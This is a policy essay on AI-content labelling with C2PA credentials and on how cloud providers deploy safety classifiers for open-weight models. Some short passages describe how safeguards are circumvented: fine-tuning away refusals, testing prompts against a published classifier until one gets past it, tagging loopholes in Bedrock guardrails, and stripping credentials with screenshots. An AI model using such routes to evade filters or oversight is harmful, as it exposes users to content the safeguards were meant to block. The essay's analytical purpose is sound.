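Receivers also differ in how much they can refuse without blocking things their users want. Gmail was already discarding huge amounts of spam, and many large senders already met most of its new requirements, so it could be strict without losing much wanted mail. Gmail also benefited directly from less spam. An internet provider that refused unsigned domain names would cut its customers off from Google and Amazon, and an installer that refused unsigned packages would fail on most projects.

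A model hub is in a better position than the internet provider, because it deals directly with both the publisher and the person downloading. It could start by refusing unsigned files only from the accounts of big AI companies, whose names impostors are most likely to use and who can easily sign their releases. Hobbyists could carry on as before. The hub's own download program could then check the signatures automatically.

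## Whether platforms that adopt Content Credentials show them

Hugging Face had no stated position on signing, but the owners of most big social platforms have publicly backed Content Credentials. Adobe, the BBC, Microsoft and three other organisations founded C2PA, the body behind the standard, in 2021. Google, OpenAI and Meta joined its steering committee in 2024, and in February 2026 C2PA counted more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications of the standard. If adoption depends mainly on companies with reach, people should by now usually see a label on AI-generated pictures on these platforms. Several investigators have tested this by uploading AI-generated files and checking whether labels appeared.

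### One picture, from generator to viewer

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a realistic picture of a flooded street and posts it on TikTok. OpenAI's software adds a signed record, called a manifest, to the image file, identifying the picture as AI-generated. TikTok's software can then check the signature, read the manifest and label the post.

According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), C2PA's specifications guarantee only that a program checking a signature can detect changes to the record and to certain parts of the file. C2PA did not design the standard to determine whether a picture is authentic. But a platform that only wants to label AI-generated pictures just has to find the entry about AI.

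The label can get lost at every stage.

| Stage | What should happen | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Making the picture | The generator attaches a signed record | It attaches nothing, or uses a different format |
| Saving and editing | The record stays in the file | A screenshot or converted copy leaves the record behind |
| Uploading | The platform reads the record before it processes the file | The platform discards the record unread |
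| Reading | The platform's software understands the record | It understands one company's records and not another's |
| Showing | Viewers see a label on the post | The platform keeps the information to itself or puts it in a description |
| Reposting | A downloaded copy still has the record | The copy has none, so the next platform finds nothing |

### Four upload tests

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes the simplest test. In October 2025 the newspaper made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, confirmed that the file had Content Credentials and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube told viewers anything, in a description they had to open, and its notice read "Altered or synthetic content" without mentioning AI. TikTok and LinkedIn had promised a year earlier to use Content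 Credentials to label AI-generated video, but Meta and Pinterest had promised this only for images.

In the same month Indicator published a much bigger audit. Over three weeks Indicator made 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled 169 of them. Pinterest did best, labelling 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators. TikTok labelled videos from its own in-app tool but no other AI videos.

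Indicator ran a second audit in March 2026, using more than 200 images and videos made with Google's, Meta's and OpenAI's tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube roughly half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images.

The newest test is from 21 September 2026. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. They uploaded all 17 to Instagram, TikTok and X, and also uploaded the eight videos to YouTube. A day later the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%.

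Eleven of the 17 files had Content Credentials that a public checking tool could verify. For those files, C2PA membership was a poor predictor of labelling.

| Platform | Its owner's position in C2PA | Labelled, all files | Labelled, files with verifiable credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Steering committee since 2024 | 14 of 17 | 11 of 11 |
| YouTube | Steering committee since 2024 | 5 of 8 | 3 of 5 |
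| TikTok | Steering committee since July 2026 | 10 of 17 | 7 of 11 |
| X | Former member, as Twitter | 7 of 17 | 7 of 11 |

X labelled as many of these files as TikTok did, although it is no longer a member. It labelled none of the six files without verifiable credentials, so it was probably reading the credentials, which any company can do because the standard is open. Eight weeks after joining the committee, TikTok failed to label both files from OpenAI, which is also on the committee. The test used very few files and one empty account, so another test could easily rank the platforms differently.

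Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded the files they had posted, where the platforms allowed it. The platforms had removed most of the original marks. The surviving marks were those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools look for, such as Google's SynthID watermark, which is in the picture itself. Only TikTok consistently attached a signal from its own label to the downloaded copy.

### Why the results don't form a trend

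The tests measured different things, so their results (one platform in eight, then a third of posts, then 61% of uploads) do not necessarily show steady progress. The Post used a single video, Indicator's second audit used tools from three companies, and the September test used tools from ten, including some that attach no Content Credentials. The September test did not include LinkedIn or Pinterest, the best performers in March. Indicator found that the device used for uploading also affected the results.

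The tests may also have counted labels differently. Seven of the 36 labels in September, six of them on Instagram, seem to have appeared only in the post's description. Without those, the platforms labelled 29 of 59 uploads, or about half.

The fairest comparison is between Indicator's two audits, because the same publication tested the same five platforms. Every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share in the second audit, and Google had become more consistent about adding credentials to its own output.

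Instagram probably improved between March and September. In September it labelled all five files from Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies whose tools Indicator had used in March. IPTC concluded in March that Instagram was not reading Content Credentials at all, but in September Instagram labelled every file that had them. YouTube may have become worse at labelling OpenAI content, because it labelled everything from OpenAI in March but missed the one OpenAI video in September.

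### What is already in people's feeds

Upload tests are an easy case for platforms because the testers leave the metadata intact. Someone who wants to deceive people can take a screenshot, which doesn't carry over the metadata, or use a tool that adds no marks.

To see how platforms treat ordinary posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 of them in August 2026 by searching for words about public affairs, such as "war", "police" and "migrants", and words about AI, such as "deepfake". Three of the researchers judged 500 of the posts by eye. Among the 400 found through the words about public affairs, they identified 43 deepfakes, of which only 14 (33%) had a label from the platform or its labelling tool. The deepfakes in the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views.

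The researchers counted a post as AI-generated only if they saw clear signs. Five posts that they had judged genuine or unclear had AI labels, so they probably missed some of the most convincing fakes. Labels were more common on the deepfakes they found using AI-related terms. People who advertise their use of AI may be more willing to label their posts, or less likely to remove the marks.

### Why labels go missing

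Some failures are mismatches between metadata formats. Meta's image generator marks pictures as AI-generated in an older metadata field defined by IPTC and attaches no Content Credentials, even though Meta is on C2PA's steering committee. In March, IPTC found that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube were not checking the older field. Google and OpenAI used different versions of Content Credentials, and Pinterest could read only OpenAI's.

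LinkedIn therefore recognised files from Google and OpenAI but not Meta, while Pinterest recognised files from OpenAI and Meta but not Google. That is probably why both scored 67%. IPTC advises AI companies to record the information in both places, which would be an easy fix. Its managing director, Brendan Quinn, told Indicator that the platforms had the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" if they made it a priority.

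A platform may also read Content Credentials without showing them to viewers. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator in 2025 that platforms sometimes used the data only internally. In Rijsbosch and colleagues' August sample, viewers could see 60% of Instagram's AI labels and 82% of YouTube's without clicking. The rest were in descriptions that took one or two clicks to open.

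Platforms have reason to be cautious about labels, because wrong ones annoy creators. Meta introduced a "Made with AI" label in May 2024 and found that it also appeared on pictures with minor AI edits, which surprised many creators. Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback* explains that Meta then changed the wording to "AI info". The new label is harder to object to but less informative, since it covers both fully generated images and retouched photographs. YPulse's *Creators are stressed about incorrect AI content labels* (2026) reports that the problem continues, and that some creators who avoid AI see the label as a "scarlet letter".

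Platforms also earn little by labelling. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* reports that in 29 days of October 2024 the "AI info" label appeared over a trillion times on Instagram and 380 billion times on Facebook. People clicked or otherwise acted on it about once in every 15,000 appearances. Many more may have noticed the label without clicking, but these figures give Meta no commercial reason to improve the information behind it. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which AI labels reduced engagement with a post, which would make creators and platforms less keen on them. Tubefilter (2026) doubts that TikTok's efforts to teach users about AI will achieve much while the app makes it easy and profitable to post AI-generated videos.

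Advertising may be the worst case. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Resemble AI, which sells deepfake detection, examined Facebook and Instagram adverts from 509 brands and flagged 3,379 files as containing AI-generated media. Only two disclosed it. Resemble AI has an interest in finding undisclosed AI, and its software will have made some mistakes, but even if half the flags were wrong, almost none of the remaining files disclosed AI use.

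### What the platforms changed in 2026

YouTube made its hidden AI labels easier to see in May. *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* says that labels for realistic AI-generated content now appear directly below long videos and on top of short ones. YouTube also began to detect such content itself when the creator hasn't declared it. Creators can remove a label they think is wrong, except in a few cases, such as when Content Credentials show that AI generated the whole video. Labels don't affect recommendations or earnings, so honest creators lose little by accepting one. But the exception gives creators who want to be able to remove a label a reason to strip the credentials before uploading.

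When TikTok joined its steering committee in July, C2PA (2026) announced that TikTok had labelled over 3 billion pieces of content as AI-generated, up from 1.3 billion videos in November 2025. The total includes creators' own labels as well as those based on Content Credentials and watermarks, and nobody knows how many AI-generated posts went unlabelled. In *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025), TikTok acknowledges that labels can disappear when people edit a video elsewhere or upload it again. It therefore adds an invisible watermark to videos uploaded with Content Credentials and to those made with some of its own tools. Only TikTok can read this watermark, so it doesn't help anyone who sees the video on another platform.

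X has started testing automatic labels that give the reason for flagging a post. Its head of brand safety showed examples in November at a conference on brand and AI safety, according to *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026). A creator who knows the reason can dispute the label more easily, and X hopes to use the feedback to improve its detection. Of the four platforms in the September test, only X had no rule requiring creators to label AI-generated content.

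On 2 December Meta introduced penalties for realistic AI-generated content that its creator hasn't labelled. If Instagram or Facebook detects such content, it will stop recommending the post until the creator adds a label or wins a review. Facebook will also restrict the whole profile or page of anyone who repeatedly breaks the rule (Hutchinson 2026, *Facebook expands AI disclosures*). Instagram's rule now covers images, which it didn't in August. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, doubts that Meta will enforce the rules properly, because it has left up so much realistic AI content.

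Like Gmail's penalties, these take away something senders care about. But they fall on the people who post, and they work only if Meta's software detects the content, so the creator of an undetected deepfake isn't penalised.

### Cameras that sign real photographs

Content Credentials can also help show that a photograph is real. In October 2023 Leica released the first consumer camera to attach them, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Sony, Nikon and Canon have since added the feature to some professional cameras, and Google's Pixel 10 phones sign every picture.

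A platform can turn an AI generator's record into a two-word label, but someone who doubts a war photograph needs the camera's record, which platforms usually strip out. LinkedIn, however, displays Content Credentials when they are available, according to *Unspectacular Feed* (2026).

*Dream machine* (2026) links Nikon's version to the work of the news agencies AP and Reuters. An agency can get original files directly from its photographers and check the signatures itself, so it can benefit without waiting for any social platform. Ozment and Schechter call this subnetwork adoption. In this case, the view that a good free tool spreads by itself looks right.

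In October 2026 Britain's Government Communications service began a trial of Content Credentials on some of its digital content, so that the public can confirm that it is genuine. People need a separate program to do this, such as Adobe's free Inspect tool. Journalists and fact-checkers might use one, but few other people will. A copy that has passed through a social platform will probably have no credentials.

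A missing credential means very little while most genuine pictures don't have one. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that platforms could deter people from stripping credentials only by treating unsigned content as suspicious, and that this would require nearly all content, real and synthetic, to have credentials. An unsigned email tells its recipient little for the same reason.

### Is joining enough?

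Joining C2PA clearly isn't enough to make a platform show Content Credentials. People who think adoption depends on intermediaries can reply that labelling works when a platform builds it into its product. In March, LinkedIn labelled everything from Google and OpenAI without any action from users. This is a good reply, but it makes a company's reach a much weaker predictor of what it will do. TikTok and YouTube are huge, yet in September both missed signed files that Instagram caught.

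Gmail benefits from its own rules, but a Content Credentials label mainly helps viewers and the people fakes imitate. The platform does the engineering, handles the complaints and may lose some engagement.

The evidence that law determines whether platforms show labels is mixed. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's marking law, told Indicator that the March results showed that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that the AI Act may have contributed to the higher labelling rates they found, by getting more generators to mark their output. But they tested too soon after August to separate the law's effect from other causes, and YouTube moved its labels before either law took effect.

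A better test will come after 1 January 2027, when California's duty on large platforms begins. The EU's Digital Services Act lists labelling as one way for very large platforms to reduce risks but doesn't strictly require it. If the platforms start showing credentials in California but not in Europe, that will be strong evidence for the third view, as OpenAI's text watermark already is.

Meta's new penalties support the fourth view's worry about mistakes that affect everybody at once. Gmail can check whether a message passes authentication, but when a picture has no metadata, Instagram has to judge from the picture itself. Instagram admits that its systems "may not always get this right" (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*), so a photographer could lose her audience until somebody reviews her case. Meta could avoid most such mistakes by penalising only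 posts whose signed record shows that AI made them, but then anyone could escape the penalty by posting a screenshot instead.

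## Who runs safety classifiers on open-weight models

A safety classifier has to estimate whether a request is harmful, because nothing attached to the request labels it. Companies that host open-weight models could run classifiers for all their customers. Some do, but they mostly use their own classifiers instead of the free ones.

### How a classifier works

A shop that runs a customer service chatbot on an open-weight model can send each customer's message to a classifier first. If the classifier returns "unsafe", the shop's software sends a stock refusal without running the chatbot. Otherwise the chatbot writes an answer, and the classifier can check that too, since an innocent-looking message can lead to a harmful reply. One classifier call can cover both the message and the answer, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*.

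Most well-known classifiers are themselves language models. Meta built the first Llama Guard by further training a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on examples sorted into six categories of harm (Stepanov and Smechov, *Opir*, 2026). The prompt contains the policy and the text to check, and the model answers "safe" or "unsafe".

Some classifiers also say how sure they are. In Wang and Li (2025), *OpenGuardrails*, the model gives a score *z* to each of the two possible answers, and software turns the scores into a probability that the text is unsafe:

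*p* = *e*^*z*(unsafe) / (*e*^*z*(safe) + *e*^*z*(unsafe))

If "safe" scores 2 and "unsafe" scores 1, the classifier's estimated probability that the text is unsafe, *p*, is about 27%. The company running the classifier chooses a threshold and flags any text with *p* at or above it. A 25% threshold would flag this text, but a 50% threshold would let it through. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also blocks more harmless requests.

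OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reads a policy that the developer writes, so a games forum could edit the policy to add a rule about posts that discuss cheating. The model returns a verdict and its reasoning, which the developer can read. OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

Separate classifiers matter more for open-weight models than for closed ones. Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the parameters can train the refusals away. As Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training*, a classifier that the host runs alongside the model still works after that, because the person who altered the model doesn't control the classifier.

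### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a service gets 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 0.1% are harmful. If its classifier catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it will flag 900 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones each day.

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 |
| Let through | 100 | 989,010 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags, or about 8%, are correct. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so wrongly flagging even 1% of them produces far more flags than the harmful requests do. For half of the flags to be correct, the classifier could flag only 0.09% of harmless requests, or about one in 1,100.

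A service that blocks everything its classifier flags will therefore reject nearly 10,000 innocent requests a day to stop 900 harmful ones. That may be worthwhile if the harm is someone learning to make a weapon, but probably not if it is rudeness. Blocking is especially difficult for an inference provider, because the same request can be harmless from a novelist and worrying from someone else, and the provider usually knows little about who is asking.

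OpenAI reduces the problem by running two classifiers in sequence. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, a small, fast one flags anything that might be relevant, and a slower reasoning model called Safety Reasoner reviews what it flagged. In the example, the slower model would read only 10,890 requests, about 1% of the total. If it also caught 90% of the harmful requests it read and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, it would flag 810 harmful requests and about 100 harmless ones, so 89% of the final flags would be right. But the service would miss 190 harmful requests instead of 100. The example is also optimistic, because a harmless request that one classifier wrongly flags is more likely than most to be wrongly flagged by another.

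Published test scores hide most of this. The usual score, F1, combines recall (the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches) with precision (the share of its flags that are right):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

About 7% of the prompts in ToxicChat, a test set of real messages to a public chatbot, are toxic. On that set, the classifier in the example would have a precision of 87% and an F1 of 0.89. On the imaginary service, where 0.1% of requests are harmful, its F1 would be 0.15. A developer who picks a classifier by its test score could find that it performs much worse in use.

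AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) advertises that Amazon's filter helps block "up to 88%" of harmful content. The announcement gives no figure for how much harmless content the filter blocks, which a customer would need to judge whether to switch it on.

### Delay and cost

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, calls a classifier "a tax on every request" because it adds delay and expense but no feature that a user asked for. Stepanov and Smechov note that most guard models have between 7 and 22 billion parameters and are slow because they write their verdicts one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Wang and Li report that 95% of checks with their compressed model finish within 275 milliseconds. Checking answers can be more disruptive than checking requests, because users are used to seeing words appear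 as the model writes them, and the service may have to hold back the text until the classifier has read it.

Smaller models are much faster. Opir, Stepanov and Smechov's classifier, reads the whole text at once instead of writing out an answer. In their tests it typically took under 30 milliseconds for a text of 1,024 tokens, and the smallest version took under 10. OpenAI sometimes avoids the delay from its slower classifier by running it while the user reads, and steps in if it finds a problem.

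Amazon's prices give an idea of the running cost. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) set the price of content filters at $0.15 per 1,000 text units of 1,000 characters each. If each of the million daily requests had 1,000 characters and each answer 2,000, the service would use three million units and pay $450 a day, or about $164,000 a year. Before the price cut, it would have paid $2,250 a day. Adding a list of forbidden topics would double the current bill.

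Cost alone can't explain why safety classifiers go unused, since OpenAI's Moderation API, a hosted classifier, is free. Developers still have to write the code that calls it, wait for its results and handle content it flags by mistake.

### Policies that don't fit

According to Mozilla.ai's *Introducing any-guardrail*, one of the biggest complaints about guard models is that their categories of harm often don't match the situation of the company using them. Each model also needs its own code to prepare the text and interpret the result, so comparing three models means writing three integrations. Mozilla.ai made any-guardrail, a free program that provides one interface for all of them.

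Wang and Li's tests show how much the definition of harm matters. Their own product came first on average, so their ranking deserves some suspicion, but the pattern among its rivals is informative. Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a middle category, "controversial", that counts as unsafe in its strict mode and safe in its loose mode.

| Classifier | F1 on ToxicChat | F1 on Aegis | F1 on SimpleSafetyTests |
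|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 53.8 | 71.5 | 99.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 51.3 | 67.8 | 98.0 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), strict | 68.9 | 91.4 | 99.5 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), loose | 82.8 | 76.0 | 97.4 |

The strict mode is 15 points better than the loose one on Aegis and 14 points worse on ToxicChat. Both modes use the same model, so the difference comes from how each test defines unsafe content. Nearly every classifier does well on SimpleSafetyTests, which consists of obvious cases. Llama Guard 4 did slightly worse than Llama Guard 3 on all three tests, so a newer version isn't necessarily an improvement.

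gpt-oss-safeguard avoids the mismatch by letting developers write the policy, but then somebody has to write it. When the software company ServiceNow wanted to compare it with its own classifier, in *AprielGuard* (2025), it had to supply a policy because the model came without one. OpenAI has since filled part of the gap. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced ready-written policies on teenagers' safety that developers can use with the model.

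The comparison by Artificial Analysis is more independent than those by the classifiers' makers. It ran Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, Granite Guardian and several others on the same 7,232 prompts. The models that caught more harm tended to block more innocent prompts, and Artificial Analysis concluded that no single classifier is best. One that misses little harm suits a children's service, while one that rarely blocks innocent prompts suits a creative writing tool.

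NVIDIA was a partner in the comparison and makes several of the models, although Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently. The comparison tested the models only on prompts, not on answers. It also timed them one request at a time on fast data-centre chips, so a busy service with cheaper hardware could expect longer delays.

### Does a free classifier give false assurance?

*OpenAI's new safety tools* (Nolan, 2025) reports that when OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, some researchers worried that companies would feel safer than they were. In the article, David Krueger, who works on AI safety at the research institute Mila, said that publishing the models would help attackers as well as defenders. Someone with a copy of the classifier can test hundreds of thousands of prompts on it until one gets past, then use that prompt on a company that relies on the same classifier. Attacks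 developed this way sometimes also work on closed models.

Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative replied that determined attackers will succeed anyway. His group had recently stumbled on a method that got past the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time. He thought free classifiers were still useful against less determined people. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute expected some short-term pain, followed by stronger defences once more researchers had studied the models.

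Trager is right about most services, which mainly face curious or careless users. But Trager also concedes Krueger's point for the few attackers who matter most, and a company is mistaken if it thinks having a classifier protects it against them. The base-rate example is another reason for caution, and it applies to secret classifiers as well as published ones.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, worried instead that if the whole industry adopts OpenAI's standards, one company's idea of safety will become everyone's. Powerful intermediaries raise the same concern. It is weaker for gpt-oss-safeguard than for classifiers with fixed categories, because developers write their own policies. But OpenAI based the free model on Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding agreement with human experts, so those experts' views probably affect how the free model interprets any policy.

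### What the clouds switch on

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to open-weight models and have safety classifiers, but they differ in whether a customer gets one by default. The table uses the four levels of uptake, from available to required. A dash means the provider's document has no date.

| Service | Classifier | Level | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon's Guardrails | Option; a customer's administrators can require it in all the company's accounts | Since April 2026 |
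| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon's scan for images of child sexual abuse | Amazon runs it itself | 2026 |
| Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft's default guardrail | On by default; for some models, customers need approval to turn it off | – |
| Microsoft Foundry (older portal) | Microsoft's content filters | On by default; customers can turn it off | – |
| Google Cloud, managed Llama models before Llama 4 | Llama Guard | On by default | Before April 2025 |
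| Google Cloud, managed Llama 4 | Llama Guard | Available; customers deploy it themselves | Since Llama 4, released in April 2025 |
| Google Cloud, Gemini 2.5 Flash and later | Google's adjustable filters | Option; off by default | – |
| OpenRouter | Llama Guard 4 | Available, as one of many models | – |
| Ollama, on a private computer | Llama Guard and others | Available, as a separate download | – |

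Microsoft, the strictest, gives every model a guardrail that checks requests and answers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, unless the customer assigns another. For what it calls Azure Direct Models, only customers whose application it has approved can turn the guardrail off. In the older version of the service, customers could do so themselves for each model they ran. Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* also warns that the filters don't run if a customer reaches the model through a different programming interface, so a technical choice that seems unrelated to safety can remove the default protection.

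Customers can also weaken the protection by accident. If someone builds an agent (a program that uses a model to carry out tasks) and gives it its own guardrail, that guardrail completely replaces the model's. If the new guardrail has no rule for the agent's use of other software, nothing checks that use. Microsoft's table of settings also seems to have its labels reversed, with "least restrictive" for the setting that flags the most content.

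Amazon lets customers decide whether to use its safety filter, Bedrock Guardrails. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* explains that a guardrail applies only when a request refers to it, so a programmer who leaves out the reference gets no filtering. Since April 2026, a company's administrators have been able to prevent this by attaching one guardrail to all the company's accounts. Every request from those accounts then goes through it. If a team has added its own guardrail, both apply and the stricter rule takes precedence. The company pays for each guardrail.

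AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026) describes a loophole that lets programmers tag part of a request for checking and leave the rest unchecked. Administrators can make the system ignore the tags, as Amazon advises, but Amazon's sample policy is set to honour the tags.

Amazon also watches some models more closely than others. According to the European Sovereign Cloud edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon keeps flagged traffic to OpenAI's closed models for up to 30 days so that software can look for abuse, but exempts OpenAI's four open-weight models. It keeps all traffic to two of Anthropic's models for up to 30 days, with exceptions for some customers. The most likely reason is that a company selling a closed model can require monitoring by contract, whereas one that gives its model away under a permissive licence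 can't.

### How Google dropped Llama Guard

Google's managed Llama service is the best example of a large cloud making a free classifier the default, but this didn't last. Google Cloud's *要求 Llama 預測*, a Chinese edition of its guide to using Llama models, describes a setting that runs Llama Guard on requests and answers and marks unsafe answers. The setting was on unless the customer turned it off, so people who used Llama through Google got the classifier without having to know it existed.

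Google Cloud says its Llama 4 service doesn't use Llama Guard, "unlike previous versions", and tells customers who want the classifier to deploy it themselves and send it their requests and answers. Google doesn't explain why it left Llama Guard out, but it mentions two limitations. Llama Guard can handle only one image, at the beginning, while a Llama 4 request can include three. It can also read less text at once than Llama 4. The English version of Google Cloud's guide, *Request Llama predictions*, now names only the two Llama 4 models.

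The earlier period gives some support to the view that adoption needs an intermediary, because every customer had the classifier as soon as Google switched it on. But Google then moved it from "on by default" to "available", and customers who upgraded to a newer model lost the protection unless they set it up themselves. The free tool had also fallen behind the model it was meant to guard, which partly supports the view that adoption depends on quality.

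Google's own models are better protected, though not uniformly. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* shows that the adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, while filters that customers can't change remain in place for some material, including child sexual abuse. Google also sells an optional filter called Model Armor, which an administrator can set to inspect or block requests to Gemini automatically, according to Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings*. Customers had to connect Model Armor to other models themselves, according to an earlier Google Cloud document that described some of these features as previews.

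The classifiers that big cloud providers turn on for their customers are mostly their own, which they can update at any time and charge for. This may not matter much for protecting users, but it matters to the makers of free classifiers, whose work reaches the public mainly through developers who choose it.

### Fifteen controls out of twenty

In September 2026, Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, published the broadest survey of what providers could do. His paper lists twenty controls that act when a model runs rather than during training, such as counting each customer's usage, filtering answers and cutting off a customer. He compared them with the documentation of Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, mostly as it stood in May 2026.

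Fifteen of the twenty controls already have a commercial basis in production. One is output filtering. Amazon sells a filter that customers configure, Anthropic enforces its own policy on its servers, OpenAI offers a free checking service, and Google lets customers set a threshold for each kind of harm. This is strong evidence that the technology isn't what holds providers back. It is much weaker evidence of use, because a control counts as ready if a major provider sells it, even if no customer has switched it on.

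Ansari then assessed each control against twelve kinds of opponent, which combine three levels of resources with four roles, such as user or deployer (the organisation that runs the model). Thirteen of the twenty controls are adequate against a user with few resources, six against a user with moderate resources and three against a user with the resources of a state.

None of the twenty safeguards is adequate against a state-level deployer. Three offer partial protection: proof that a model ran inside protected hardware, signatures on an agent's actions, and limits on how fast a customer can send requests. The other seventeen are inadequate. Nearly all of them depend on the honesty of whoever runs the model, and a government that runs it on its own machines can leave them out.

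These ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second person independently rated seven of the twenty controls for readiness, agreeing exactly on five and differing by one step on the other two. Ansari also left out Microsoft, the specialist inference providers and private computers, so the figure of fifteen applies to the best-resourced part of the market. A small company that sells cheap access to open-weight models may have far fewer of these controls.

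### App stores and model hubs

App stores can reject an app but can't see what its users type, so their rules mostly cover what developers must build. Apple's review guidelines require apps with user-generated content to filter objectionable material and give people a way to report it. Google Play requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive results inside the app. A reviewer can confirm in a minute that a report button exists, but testing how well a filter works takes many attempts.

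Apple's and Google's app stores have a poor record on nudification apps. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, reported finding dozens of apps in each store that could undress people in photographs, although both stores forbid such material. Apple and Google removed some of the apps after the report. Both companies have far more resources than this small non-profit, which found the apps by searching, so they could have found them first. The EU's new ban on such systems may give the stores a stronger reason to look for them.

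Cloud platforms have similar rules in their contracts. AWS forbids customers from using any of its AI services, including other companies' models, to make sexual images of people without their consent. Amazon can cut off a customer who breaks this rule, but it has to detect the violation first.

Model hubs distribute files and don't see what people do with them. In 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, banned models made to imitate real people after pressure from payment companies. The news site 404 Media then found that users had moved thousands of these models to Hugging Face, whose rules forbid sexual content made without consent. California's coming duty on model hosts concerns hidden marks and doesn't require publishers to supply a safety classifier with a model.

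### Models on private machines

None of the controls described so far applies to a person who runs a downloaded model at home, and Ansari notes that no shared system monitors such a model. He expects compression to give ordinary computers more of the abilities that once needed a data centre. People who think the importance of intermediaries is overstated regard this as decisive, because those who most want to avoid a classifier have the most reason to leave hosted services.

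It is hard to say how much use escapes in this way, because private copies don't send usage data to anyone. SentinelLABS and Censys found 175,000 Ollama installations that anyone on the internet could reach, and there must be many more that outsiders can't. If each of those found handled 100 requests a day, which is a guess and probably a high one for a home computer, together they would handle 17.5 million. OpenAI said in mid-2025 that people sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion prompts a day, so the installations would amount to less than 1% of the traffic of one hosted service. Ten times as many would still be only 7%. ChatGPT isn't an open-weight model, and this comparison could easily be wrong by a large factor, but hosted services very probably handle most of what people ask AI to do.

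Classifiers run by app providers can help with some harms but not others. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice to a distressed teenager, the teenager was almost certainly using somebody's app, and a classifier at the app's provider could have helped. But one person with a decent computer and a downloaded model can make a sexual image of a classmate, and a filter on 99% of the world's traffic would not prevent it. Nor would it stop a government that wants a model without limits.

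Intermediaries can have some influence even on private machines. People usually download models from a hub and run them with a program such as Ollama, whose makers could include a small classifier and switch it on by default, as Apple does with notarisation. Opir's smallest versions have fewer than 100 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of the models people run at home, so the extra delay might be hard to notice. A determined person could turn the classifier off or use another program, but it could protect a family or small business that runs a model privately and has never heard of safety classifiers.
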